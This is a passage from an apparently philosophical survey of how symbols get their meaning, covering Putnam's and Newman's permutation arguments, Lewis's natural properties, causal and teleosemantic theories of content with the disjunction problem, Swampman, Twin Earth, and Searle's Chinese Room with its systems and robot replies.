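Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, uses this result to limit his own method of defining terms by their role. *Local descriptivism* uses old words to define a few new ones, such as "Neptune", and he still thinks it is a large part of the truth about reference. *Global descriptivism* applies the method to the whole vocabulary at once, like Harnad's learner with only a dictionary. Any world with enough things in it then satisfies any consistent theory. Lewis takes it as obvious that we can be wrong about more than how many things there are, so he concludes that something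 besides our theories must constrain reference.

Having some old words isn't always enough to fix what the new ones are about. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) applies Newman's reasoning to theories whose old words describe only observable things. The Ramsey sentence of such a theory is true if and only if the theory has a model that agrees with the observations and contains the right number of unobservable things. Lewis's definition of "Neptune" avoids this problem because "planet" and "pulls" already applied to things that nobody had seen.

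### Is a causal link just more theory?

The natural reply to Putnam is that CAT is about Tibbles because Tibbles causes the robot to write it. Light from Tibbles reaches the camera and triggers the test, while the cherry plays no causal role. Any causal theory of reference would therefore rule out the permuted interpretation.

Putnam answers that this is "just more theory". Suppose we add the token CAUSES to the robot's model, along with the sentence "A CAT CAUSES the token CAT". We can permute the larger model too, leaving the robot's tokens in place and moving the other objects as before. CAUSES then stands for a strange relation that the cherry has to the token, and the new sentence is true even though CAT is still about the cherry.

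Lewis thinks this misunderstands the constraint, and he credits Michael Devitt with making the same point earlier. The constraint requires a correct interpretation to conform to the causal facts, rather than to make a sentence about causation true. The cherry doesn't cause the robot to write CAT, so the permuted interpretation is wrong whatever sentences the robot stores.

The rejoinder is convincing. Deleting the robot's sentence about CAUSES wouldn't disconnect its camera, and adding the sentence to a robot without a camera wouldn't give it one. Lewis suggests two reasons why people miss this. A sceptic can always ask how the words in the latest answer get *their* reference, so the defender can never win the debate, even if the answer is correct. People also tend to assume that we decide what our words refer to, in which case any constraint would have to be something we say or think. Lewis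 thinks the paradox refutes this assumption.

Lewis also notices that Putnam exempts people who claim to grasp things by supernatural means. If "just more theory" were a good objection, it should apply to their claims too. Lewis can't see why sensing a cat supernaturally would fix reference any better than holding it.

But the rejoinder doesn't specify which causal facts matter. The course handout *Putnam's paradox* (2025) presents this objection as a separate part of Putnam's case. People can refer to horses through their own contact with horses or by relying on an expert, so a causal theorist has to explain what makes a causal chain the right one. Even the right chain leaves open which kind of thing CAT is about, as in the tabby example.

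### Lewis's natural properties

To solve the paradox, Lewis adapts a suggestion by G. H. Merrill that only some classes of things are eligible to be what a word is about, because only some follow real similarities and differences in nature. He doesn't rely on causation for this. He prefers to include causal information in the descriptions that define a word, and he accepts that it is then just more theory.

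For Lewis, eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things are more eligible than metal things, and green things are less eligible than either. "Grue" things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, are less eligible still, but more eligible than a random assortment. The most eligible properties are the ones that fundamental physics describes, such as mass and charge. Being a cat is far from fundamental, but we could in principle define it in physical terms with a shorter chain of definitions than a random class would need. The right interpretation best balances making our theory true with giving our words eligible referents.

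Lewis's constraint applies to an interpretation as a whole, so it can count against Putnam's reinterpretations even though cherries seem to be about as natural a kind as cats. "Being on" is a fairly simple relation, while the permuted ON can be defined only by way of π. In Putnam's other version, "on" is unchanged, but the definition of "cat\*" needs a clause about whether any cherries are on trees. The constraint would also favour "rabbit" over "white rabbit" as the meaning of "gavagai", assuming that rabbits are the more natural class. But Lewis says that temporary stages of rabbits, or undetached parts of them, may be nearly as eligible as rabbits, and he is content with some indeterminacy of this kind.

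Lewis's answer requires a substantial claim about the world, namely that classes are real and divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, a paper with the same title as Lewis's, calls this claim "anti-nominalism". Lewis more or less accepts what Newman called absurd, though he can at least point to physics as a way of finding out which properties are special.

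This may not have been Lewis's considered view. *Against Magnetism* (2013) argues that there is no evidence he ever held that naturalness directly helps determine what words mean, and that his actual account of language gives good reasons to reject the idea. Even in the 1984 paper, Lewis says it would be better to start with the content of thoughts and that he discusses words only because Putnam does.

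The permutation proof held the meanings of logical words fixed. *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* discusses whether the candidate meanings of "and" or "every" can be more or less natural too.

### Matching a model to a house

These arguments leave structure plenty to do once something else has fixed the relations. Suppose a robot arrives in a house with this model of its rooms:

R1 —DOOR— R2 —DOOR— R3 —STAIRS— R4

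A house has a study with a door to the hall, a hall with a door to the kitchen, and stairs from the kitchen down to the cellar. A robot represents these rooms with four tokens, R1 to R4. Nobody has told it which token stands for which room, but its symbols DOOR and STAIRS already mean doors and stairs. R4 is linked to another token by STAIRS but to none by DOOR, so it must stand for the cellar, the only room with stairs and no door. R3 has both kinds of link, so it must be the kitchen. DOOR links R2 to R3, so R2 is the hall, which leaves R1 for the study. Only one of the 24 ways to assign the tokens to the rooms fits.

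If a door replaces the stairs and a pantry replaces the cellar, the rooms form a row with a door between each pair of neighbours, and the model fits equally well in either direction. R1 could stand for the study or the pantry. If someone tells the robot which, that also settles what the other three tokens stand for.

Once the relations are fixed, there are as many fitting assignments as there are ways to shuffle the rooms without changing which are connected and how. An asymmetric house has only one, which leaves every room where it is. Newman mentions a group of four people who each know exactly two of the others, so their map is a ring. This map fits the group in eight ways. Identifying one person reduces the eight to two, because that person's two acquaintances can still swap places.

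If DOOR and STAIRS could stand for any relations at all, Newman's construction would make all 24 assignments fit the first house. But if the robot knows that one of them stands for doors and the other for stairs, it can tell which is which by counting, because DOOR connects two pairs of tokens, STAIRS connects one, and the house has two doors and one staircase. The robot may therefore need only a short list of candidate relations, not the exact meaning of each symbol, and Lewis's natural properties would supply such a list.

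Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other make our theory true, which tells us little more than how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are, and this tells us a great deal.

### Sloman's axioms and tethers

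Aaron Sloman's *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) appeared five years before Harnad's paper and gives structure a much larger role than that paper does. Sloman holds that a set of axioms can partly define its own terms by limiting what could satisfy them, as the axioms of Euclidean geometry do for "point" and "line". A robot's procedures can do the same. If the robot uses a map to guide its movements and predict their results, its predictions will be correct only in some surroundings.

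A model's structure may leave several candidates for what its symbols are about, and causal links to the world narrow them down. Sloman thinks these links never remove all the ambiguity, and that they can be few and indirect, like our own links to atoms or Julius Caesar. He later called this *symbol tethering* rather than symbol grounding, because the links hold a whole theory in place and needn't attach to every symbol.

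The causal links needn't be sensors either. Sloman imagines two programs, one with cameras, mechanical arms and a text terminal, and the other with only the terminal. The second shares almost all of the first one's code, including enough to support the use of sensors, and it can learn about the same world by communicating with others. But a terminal is still a causal link. Without any such link, Sloman says, a thinker could have thoughts only about an abstract possible world, not about the Tower of London or magnetism.

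Whether structure can supply most of a symbol's meaning, despite Putnam's and Newman's objections, depends on what is already fixed. In the four-room house, structure eliminates 23 of the 24 ways to assign the room tokens if DOOR and STAIRS have their meanings, and none if they could mean anything. Not every link to the world is enough. If a camera ties R4 to the cellar but DOOR and STAIRS could still mean anything, the other three room tokens can be assigned to the other three rooms in any of six ways.

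A routine that steers the robot through doors would be much more useful, because it would link DOOR to doors in general. The model's structure could then extend that link to rooms the robot has never entered. This still assumes that DOOR means the same thing for doors the routine has never dealt with, an assumption that may need something like Lewis's naturalness to justify it. So Sloman's few scattered links can be enough, but only if some of them fix relations, not just particular things.

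A thinker without any links to the world could still draw conclusions from its axioms. On Lutz's more generous reading, it could also know a structure in detail, as a mathematician can know all about a graph that doesn't represent any real object. Its symbols would have an inferential role without referring to anything in particular in our world.

Sloman also argues that a computer can refer to its own internal states without sensors. His basic definition is that, for a machine, a symbol refers to an object if the symbol makes the machine's activities relate to or involve that object. A memory address refers to a location in memory because the machine reads and changes that location when it uses the address.

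Putnam could permute the memory locations too, and every stored sentence about their contents would keep its truth value. But an instruction to clear location 5 clears location 5, not location 9. The permuted interpretation doesn't match the wiring, so Lewis's reply works here as it did for the camera. Sloman conjectures that more sophisticated kinds of reference are possible only on the basis of this internal kind. Putnam's result doesn't support that conjecture, because the wiring rules out the permuted interpretation for a camera as well as for a memory chip.

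Even inside the machine, structure can leave the meaning of symbols undecided. Sloman's example is a computer that uses 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Its AND operation gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we read 1 as "false" and 0 as "true", the same operation gives "false" only when both inputs are false, so it is now OR. The other logical operations can be reinterpreted in the same way, and nothing in the formal manipulations favours one reading. Sloman thinks the choice is settled when the machine does more with its symbols, such as checking stored statements and rejecting some of them, or relying on them to make plans that satisfy its own desires. True statements would then be, roughly, the ones that pass the checks and make plans succeed. He admits that neither connection is simple, because a check can contain errors and a true belief combined with a false one can lead to a disastrous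 plan.

Sloman's basic definition also has trouble with errors. Suppose a circuit fault makes the computer fetch location 9 whenever it uses the address for location 5. An engineer would say that the machine is reading the wrong location. But the machine's activities now involve location 9, so by Sloman's definition the address refers to location 9 and the machine is reading the right location.

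## If application conditions fix meaning, how can a symbol be misapplied?

Sloman's faulty circuit is an example of a general difficulty. If a symbol is about whatever it responds to in practice, it can never respond to the wrong thing. But application conditions clearly have something to do with meaning. People teach a child the word "cup" by showing them cups, and a child who calls every bowl and bucket a cup hasn't learnt the word yet.

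### Circumstances and consequences

In the 1920s and 1930s, the logical positivists turned this thought into a theory called *verificationism*. It holds that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it, so someone who understands "the kettle is boiling" knows which observations would show that it is. The theory offers a simple explanation of how anyone could learn a language, since a learner can observe when other people assert a sentence. It also implies that a statement has no factual meaning if no possible observation would count for or against it.

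In *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), Michael Dummett argued that a word's meaning includes both the conditions for applying it and the consequences of applying it. His example is "Boche", a term of abuse for Germans. Its users apply it to anyone who is German, and infer that the person is barbarous and crueller than other Europeans. Someone who knew only when people apply the word would think it simply meant "German". People who refuse to use it reject the inference from the conditions for applying it to the consequences.

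Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on this pair. A parrot could learn to squawk "red" at exactly the things a person calls red. But it couldn't conclude that those things are coloured, or that they aren't green, so Brandom denies that it has the concept of red. Knowing the consequences alone isn't enough either. A soldier who is AWOL (absent without leave) is liable to arrest, but so is a burglar, so someone who knows only that AWOL soldiers are liable to arrest doesn't know what "AWOL" means. The household robot would resemble the parrot if it had a camera test for cups but no rules about them. If it had the rule that cups hold liquid but no test, its symbol CUP could also mean "jug".

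By application conditions, Dummett and Brandom mean the circumstances in which it is *right* to apply a word. Brandom explains rightness by a social practice in which speakers hold one another to what they have said, and he doesn't try to explain that practice without mentioning norms. This is a reasonable starting point for a theory of conversation, but it is less helpful for explaining how a brain or a machine could have meaningful symbols in the first place. Philosophers who want to explain this have usually started from the circumstances in which a system *does* apply a symbol.

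### The horse detector

Suppose a camera watches a field, and its program writes HORSE 100 times. On 95 of those occasions there is a horse in front of it, and on the other five there is a cow at dusk. It seems obvious that the program made five mistakes. But that depends on what HORSE means, and several meanings fit the record better than "horse" does:

| Candidate meaning of HORSE | Mistakes in 100 uses |
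|---|---|
| horse | 5 |
| horse or cow at dusk | 0 |
| animal | 0 |
| thing that produces a horse-like image | 0 |

The simplest causal theory holds that a symbol represents whatever causes it. If a cow seen at dusk causes HORSE, then HORSE is partly about cows at dusk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the theory therefore counts every would-be error as a correct use. This is called the *disjunction problem* because HORSE ends up meaning "horse or cow at dusk". Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984) gave the problem its best-known form.

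Counting what causes a symbol's uses doesn't explain how it can be misapplied. Suppose horses cause 95 of every 100 uses of HORSE, and cows seen at dusk cause the other 5. If HORSE means whatever most reliably accompanies it, then it means "horse or cow at dusk", which covers all 100 uses, and the 5 caused by cows aren't mistakes. A symbol also doesn't have to be used correctly most of the time. Beavers splash their tails to warn each other of danger, and the splash could still mean danger if most splashes were false alarms.

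Robert Rupert suggested counting in the other direction, by how often each natural kind triggers the symbol when the system meets it. If 95% of the 100 horses the camera has seen triggered HORSE, but only 1% of the 500 cows did, then on his account HORSE means horse. "Horse or cow at dusk" isn't a natural kind, so it isn't a candidate. But cups aren't a natural kind either, so the proposal doesn't help with CUP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds another difficulty. A child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig, in which case the child's concept of a pig would be about the question.

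Questions are a problem for causal theories generally, because a symbol can have causes it isn't about even when nobody makes a mistake. If someone asks the program which animal wears a saddle and it correctly answers HORSE, the question causes the symbol HORSE, but HORSE isn't about the question.

Another suggestion is that only what causes HORSE in normal conditions, such as daylight, determines its meaning. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain why HORSE should keep its daylight meaning at dusk, when it could mean "horse or cow" instead. We also need a way to identify normal conditions without defining them as the ones in which the program applies HORSE correctly.

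### States that can't be false

One theory from artificial intelligence accepts that a machine's states are never wrong. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted two views of machine knowledge. On the usual view, a machine knows something if it stores a sentence expressing it or can derive that sentence from others it stores. On his *situated-automata* view, knowledge is a relation between the machine's state and the state of its surroundings, and the machine needn't contain any sentences.

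The exact definition is in a paper by Rosenschein that forms part of Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*. A *world*, w, is a complete history of the machine and its surroundings, and a *location*, a, is a part of either that can have different values, such as a register in the machine's memory. The information in the value v is the set of all possible moments at which a has that value:

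Mₐ(v) = {(w, t) | w(a, t) = v}

When the location has the value v, it carries the information that p if p is true at every moment when the location has that value. This information is never false, because the present moment is one of those moments. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, use the same idea for a system with several components. A component knows a fact if the fact holds in every overall state of the system in which that component has its current state.

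Under this definition, if cows in the field at dusk can trigger HORSE, then HORSE never carries the information that a horse is there, even on the 95 occasions when one is. If nothing else triggers it, it carries the information that there is a horse or a cow at dusk. A designer could leave cows out of the possible histories, and then HORSE would carry the information that there is a horse. But if a cow turns up, the designer's description of the field is wrong, and the definition doesn't apply to what has happened.

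That is not a defect when the theory is used to build machines. The 1994 summary *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* quotes an example from Leslie Kaelbling. The programmer specifies that it is raining whenever bit 1 is on, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. A compiler then produces a circuit with an output that is on only if the ground is wet. Rosenschein proves that if the inputs are true and the description of the world is accurate, every later state of such a machine is also true. If a spider short-circuits the rain sensor, the proof no longer applies, because an input is false.

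To call that input false, though, we need something besides the information it carries. Rosenschein uses a separate function that assigns to each value the condition that the world "is intended to satisfy". The input is false because the designer intended it to stand for rain and there is no rain. So the theory allows for error, but only relative to derived meaning. Fagin and colleagues likewise call their notion of knowledge external, because the designer reasons with it and the machine can't use it to answer questions.

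Rosenschein and Michal Irani later developed a version in which the link between a state and the world is only probable. When HORSE appears, a horse would be 95% likely. But it would also be certain that there is either a horse or, at dusk, a cow, so probability doesn't favour the simpler meaning. Using probabilities also makes separate pieces of information harder to combine. Suppose the program wrote HORSE six times at dusk, for five cows and one horse. When HORSE appears and the clock shows that it is dusk, the chance of a horse drops from 95% to about 17%.

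### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske began from a similar relation, which he called *indication*. A state indicates a condition if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of the condition is one. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop indicating this if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them. A state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, so Dretske had to explain how a symbol that starts by indicating something can later misrepresent it.

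In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske argued that learning fixes a symbol's meaning. During training, a teacher makes sure that the learner applies the symbol HORSE only to horses, in good light and with no distractions, so HORSE acquires the function of indicating horses. If the learner later applies HORSE to a cow at dusk, this is a mistake because the symbol already has its meaning.

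Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning stops. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for some time before they settle on the correct use, and they may keep adjusting it afterwards. His more serious objection concerns a cow that might have wandered past at dusk on the last day of training. The learner would have responded to it with HORSE. So we could equally well say that the learner was trained to detect horses-or-cows-at-dusk, and that no such cow happened to come by. The teacher meant HORSE to be for horses, but a theory meant to explain where meaning comes from can't appeal to what the teacher meant.

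In later work Dretske relied more heavily on functions, and he found a difficulty with them. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Oxygen is harmful to them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like misrepresentation in nature, but the magnets are in error only if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, they are working perfectly.

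Dretske then proposed that a creature can represent something definite only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. A person can learn to recognise horses by their hoofbeats, smell or tracks, so their thoughts of horses can't be about any fixed list of signals. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so the list of signals a creature ever learned to use is fixed by then. Dretske could include signals the creature might have learned, but it isn't clear that this would work.

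### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory doesn't depend on the past. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, describes the relations in Fodor's theory as synchronic, meaning that they hold at a single time, and Dretske's account as genetic. Fodor's idea is that mistakes depend on correct uses, while correct uses don't depend on mistakes. People sometimes take a cow for a horse because they respond to horses and the cow looks like one. They don't respond to horses because they sometimes respond to cows. According to Fodor, HORSE means horse if:

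1. it is a law that horses cause HORSE;
2. anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, and horses don't cause HORSE because of that other thing;
3. the dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from horses to HORSE would immediately break the others.

The last condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes them salivate only because food did so earlier, but saliva doesn't mean food. As a candidate meaning of HORSE, "horse or cow at dusk" fails the dependence condition, because the disjunction causes HORSE only through horses.

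This gives the intuitive answer, but the dependence may not exist. The camera's program responds to certain patterns of light. If someone painted every horse in the field with zebra stripes, the horses might stop triggering HORSE while the cows at dusk still triggered it. Both links depend on the link from a kind of image to HORSE, so by Fodor's conditions HORSE would mean that kind of image. And if the program responds to many different images of horses, there may be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case the theory can't identify a meaning for HORSE. An electrode in the brain, or a loose wire in the camera, could also produce the symbol whether or not horses ever did.

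Fodor could reply that people differ from the camera. Someone who discovers that they have been calling a cow a horse will stop, because they are trying to use the word for horses. This explains well why their mistakes depend on their correct uses, but it assumes that "horse" already means horse for them, which the dependence was supposed to explain.

### Millikan and the frog

Ruth Millikan's theory also uses functions, but it focuses on the systems that use a representation rather than those that produce it. Her theory is a form of *teleosemantics*, the view that a symbol's content depends on the function for which selection or learning favoured it. The usual example is a frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Its visual system produces a signal that its prey-catching system uses. The prey-catching system exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it could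 feed them only when there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that the signal means "there's frog food". If the frog snaps at a black dot that an experimenter moves past it, the frog has made a mistake.

The signal doesn't have to be reliable, as long as food was there often enough in the past for snapping to be worthwhile. The standard of correctness also comes from biology. A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning, and a biologist can tell this without assuming that hearts mean anything. So Millikan can say that something has gone wrong without first saying what any symbol means.

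Fodor objected that natural selection doesn't distinguish between "food" and "small, dark, moving thing". If nearly all the small, dark, moving things around a frog are flies, snapping at such things is as good for the frog as snapping at food. The usual reply is that a trait's function depends on which of its effects caused selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping helped their owners survive.

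This reply distinguishes pumping from thumping, but it doesn't fully solve the frog case. Frogs caught food *by* responding to small, dark, moving things, so being food and looking that way both helped cause the selection. Karen Neander thinks the frog's visual signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing". The visual system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to that. On her theory, a frog that snaps at a black dot is right, while a brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand is wrong. She and Millikan agree about the frog's history but disagree about which part of it determines the content.

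Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind animals, makes the choice harder. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things trigger, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, and she accepts that result. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would happily run towards a red flag planted in a crowd of them. Pietroski's view that the state is about red seems better, and it fits Neander's theory.

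Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that the content of a frog's signals is partly indeterminate. That is plausible for frogs, which have no need to distinguish food from what looks like food. Such indeterminacy would be harder to accept for people, who can wonder whether something that looks like a fly is a fly.

Suppose the detector opens a stable gate whenever it writes HORSE, and the farmer keeps it because it lets the horses in. His choice gives HORSE the function of finding horses, but its meaning is still derived, like that of the vending machine's state. Intrinsic meaning requires a selection process that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Besides natural selection over many generations, many teleosemantic theories count learning within a lifetime, and some philosophers extend the idea to the training of language models.

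### Swampman

Teleosemantics makes a symbol's meaning depend on its history, which leads to a strange result. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident and forming an exact physical copy of him. This creature, Swampman, would discuss philosophy with Davidson's friends, who wouldn't notice the difference. But neither natural selection nor learning shaped him, so according to teleosemantics his brain states have no functions and his thoughts aren't about anything.

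Some of Swampman's thoughts would differ from Davidson's. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, since he wasn't there, and the house he thinks of as his own belongs to someone else. But it is hard to believe that he could look at a red apple without it seeming to him that something is red.

Dretske tried to weaken this intuition with a story about a car. A storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol in its tank. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so there is nothing it is failing to do, even though we might want to call it broken. This seems right about the gauge, but anyone who thinks Swampman is conscious has a reason to treat him differently.

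Millikan and Neander reply that teleosemantics is a theory of what meaning actually is in the creatures we know, much as chemistry explains what water is. Something could resemble water in every obvious way and not be water, and Swampman could likewise seem to have thoughts without having any. If the theory works well for real animals, they say, we should revise our opinion of Swampman instead of the theory. That is a fair way to test a scientific theory, but the case for teleosemantics then depends on its results for real animals, and the dispute about the frog is still unresolved.

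### Twin Earth

The comparison with water comes from a thought experiment that Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. This liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone knew the composition of water, a speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have applied the word "water" on the same visible evidence and drawn the same conclusions from it, such as that the liquid is safe to drink.

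Putnam held that the two speakers were nevertheless talking about different substances. If a traveller brought a glass of XYZ to Earth, the speaker on Earth would call it "water" and be wrong. Kripke supports a similar conclusion by arguing that a name can refer to someone even when its users are almost completely mistaken about that person. So two people can have the same dispositions to apply a word, and draw the same inferences from it, even though its correct application conditions are different for each of them.

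The speaker in 1750 would not have been wrong if "water" then covered any liquid with the familiar properties and chemists later narrowed its meaning. Some words may work somewhat like this. People used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that they couldn't tell apart, and we now count both as jade. But speakers in 1750 could surely have wondered whether some clear liquid was really water, and that question makes little sense if anything that looks and tastes right is water by definition.

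Fodor's theory has trouble with both words. If H₂O and XYZ could each cause a speaker to think "water", then neither causal link depends on the other in the one-sided way the theory requires. The speaker can't distinguish the liquids, so breaking either link would break both. A theory based on history does better, because only H₂O has ever been in Earth's taps. But the liquid that helped people on Earth survive can also be described as one that quenches thirst, and XYZ fits that description too.

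### Actual and correct application conditions

Actual application conditions alone can't fix what a symbol is about. If they could, the camera would never misidentify a cow, and speakers on Earth and Twin Earth would mean the same thing by "water". Each repair therefore uses training, dependence or selection to pick out which actual causes determine meaning.

Correct application conditions settle reference, but explaining a symbol's meaning by them would be circular, as with CUP. The circle can in principle be broken, because something can go wrong in ways that don't involve meaning, as when a heart stops pumping. Teleosemantics uses this kind of failure to explain misrepresentation, so of the three repairs it has the best claim to avoid presupposing what it set out to explain. But it has not yet shown that functions are specific enough to distinguish food from black dots. In the discussion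 below the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan goes further, saying that no informational or teleological theory so far picks out content as fine-grained and determinate as we assume mental representations have.

A complete list of the things a word correctly applies to would still leave out part of its meaning. Suppose, as Fodor does, that every creature with a heart also has a kidney. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" then correctly apply to exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning. For Dummett and Brandom, the other half of meaning is the consequences of applying a word. These can explain the difference, since only "creature with a heart" implies that the animal has an organ for pumping blood.

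## Does the Chinese Room show that sensors are not enough?

According to causal theories and teleosemantics, a symbol can get its meaning from facts its user doesn't know. A frog doesn't know what its ancestors ate, for example, and people can use the name "Gödel" without knowing how it reached them. John Searle's Chinese Room argument challenges this idea because it suggests that a system could have suitable links to the world and still understand nothing.

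In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the argument against what he called *strong AI*, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

### Schank's restaurants

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say no if asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a *script*, a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

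Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing the program's work by hand in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match characters in one batch with characters in another, purely by their shapes, and which characters to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions, or that they call the rules the program and the characters he hands back the answers.

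With practice and better rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers English questions about English stories, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. We can state the argument like this:

1. If running a certain program is enough by itself for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
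2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program isn't enough by itself for understanding Chinese.

The argument is valid, and it doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program. If someone writes a better program, the man can follow that one instead.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often think. He denies only that anything thinks *solely* because it runs a program. He agrees that machines can think, because he regards people as machines of a kind. He even agrees that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, since brains fit that description. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, objects that the argument is therefore irrelevant to whether computers do or can think.

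### Memorising the room

The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of characters. According to the *systems reply*, the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. The man does roughly the job of a computer's processor, and a believer in strong AI needn't think a processor understands anything by itself.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, leave the room, and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't understand it either, because it would be only a part of him.

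This inference is invalid as it stands, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart can weigh 300 grams even though the man doesn't. Searle needs to add a principle about understanding, such as that a person understands whatever any part of them understands. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, reports that many people think Searle has confused two systems that are in the same place.

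Daniel Dennett made a similar complaint in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. The claim, he wrote, is that the whole system has powers that the man lacks, not that bits of paper give the man's brain new powers. Dennett had also said that he understands English but his brain doesn't, which Searle found as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Even if Searle is right about that, it doesn't support his inference, because the pizza example goes from what a person does to what a part of them does. Searle needs to show that if a part of the man understood Chinese, the man would too.

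He also denied assuming that no second mind could depend on his own mental processes without his knowing. He said he assumed only that you can't understand Chinese if you don't know what any Chinese words mean. That is surely true, but it leaves open whether "you" should refer to the man or the system.

Searle has a better argument against the idea that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggles follow which. Suppose a waiter puts a hamburger in front of the man and asks him in Chinese what it is. The man can see the hamburger, but none of his memorised rules apply to what he sees, because they connect characters only with other characters. The whole system has this problem, not just the man, since nothing in it connects any character with hamburgers.

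Searle also objects that the systems reply would make understanding too common. If input, output and a program in between were enough, a stomach might understand something, because we can describe digestion as information processing. He says it doesn't matter that the room takes in writing and the stomach takes in food, because only outside observers treat either as information. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because one Chinese dictionary makes sense of all the room's answers, including new ones, whereas someone reading a stomach's contents as answers about restaurants would probably have to invent a new code for every meal.

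### The man in the robot

If the trouble is that nothing connects the characters with hamburgers, we could connect them. The *robot reply* is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can do something like seeing, walking and eating.

Searle first points out that people who give the robot reply concede part of his case. They add causal relations with the outside world, so they no longer treat understanding as purely a matter of manipulating symbols. He is right, but this is a problem only for strong AI, because people who think that symbols need grounding already accept that manipulating symbols is not enough.

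Searle then puts the man inside the robot. Some of the characters that reach the man now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's limbs. The man doesn't know either of these things, and to him the camera's signals are just more Chinese. Searle concludes that neither the man nor the robot understands anything, and that the robot moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

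Suppose the man does the processing for the household robot. When a cup is in view, the camera test sends him a certain character. He looks it up and hands out others, and the arm pours coffee. According to a causal theory, the character is about cups if cups cause it in the right way, even though the man can't inspect those causes. The robot uses the character to find cups, and the man is one of its components. His not knowing what the character means doesn't show that the robot doesn't know, just as you can know what "cup" means even though no single neuron in your brain does.

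Fodor defended a version of the robot reply in a 1980 commentary, *Searle on what only brains can do*. He agreed with Searle that running a program isn't enough for a system's symbols to be about anything, but he thought the right causal links between the symbols and the world would be enough. In his view, the man in the robot shows only that Searle hasn't described the right kind of link. Fodor admitted that he couldn't say what the right kind was, and he later tried to do so with his theory of asymmetric dependence.

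Searle replied with an example in which egg foo yung, a Chinese dish, causes the character for it to reach the man in the room. If the man doesn't learn what it means, Searle says, the causal link has added nothing to the character's interpretation. If he does learn, the link matters only because it has produced something further in his mind, so symbols and causes alone no longer explain the meaning.

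A causal theorist should reject the first half of this dilemma. On their view, the character refers to egg foo yung because it stands in the right causal relation to the dish, whether or not that link helps anyone interpret the character. As in Lewis's answer to Putnam, the relation only has to exist, and the man doesn't have to know about it.

Ordinary speakers don't know much about these relations either. People in 1750 could refer to water without knowing that it was H₂O or knowing anything about XYZ. Searle might reply that they at least knew water as the clear stuff they drank, while the man associates nothing with his character. That difference is real, but it concerns what the man has in mind, and it doesn't show that the robot's character isn't about egg foo yung.

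### Why the man can't memorise a camera

The robot is also a problem for Searle's answer to the systems reply, which is that the man could memorise the rules and the characters and so contain the whole system himself. The robot's system includes a camera, which he can't memorise.

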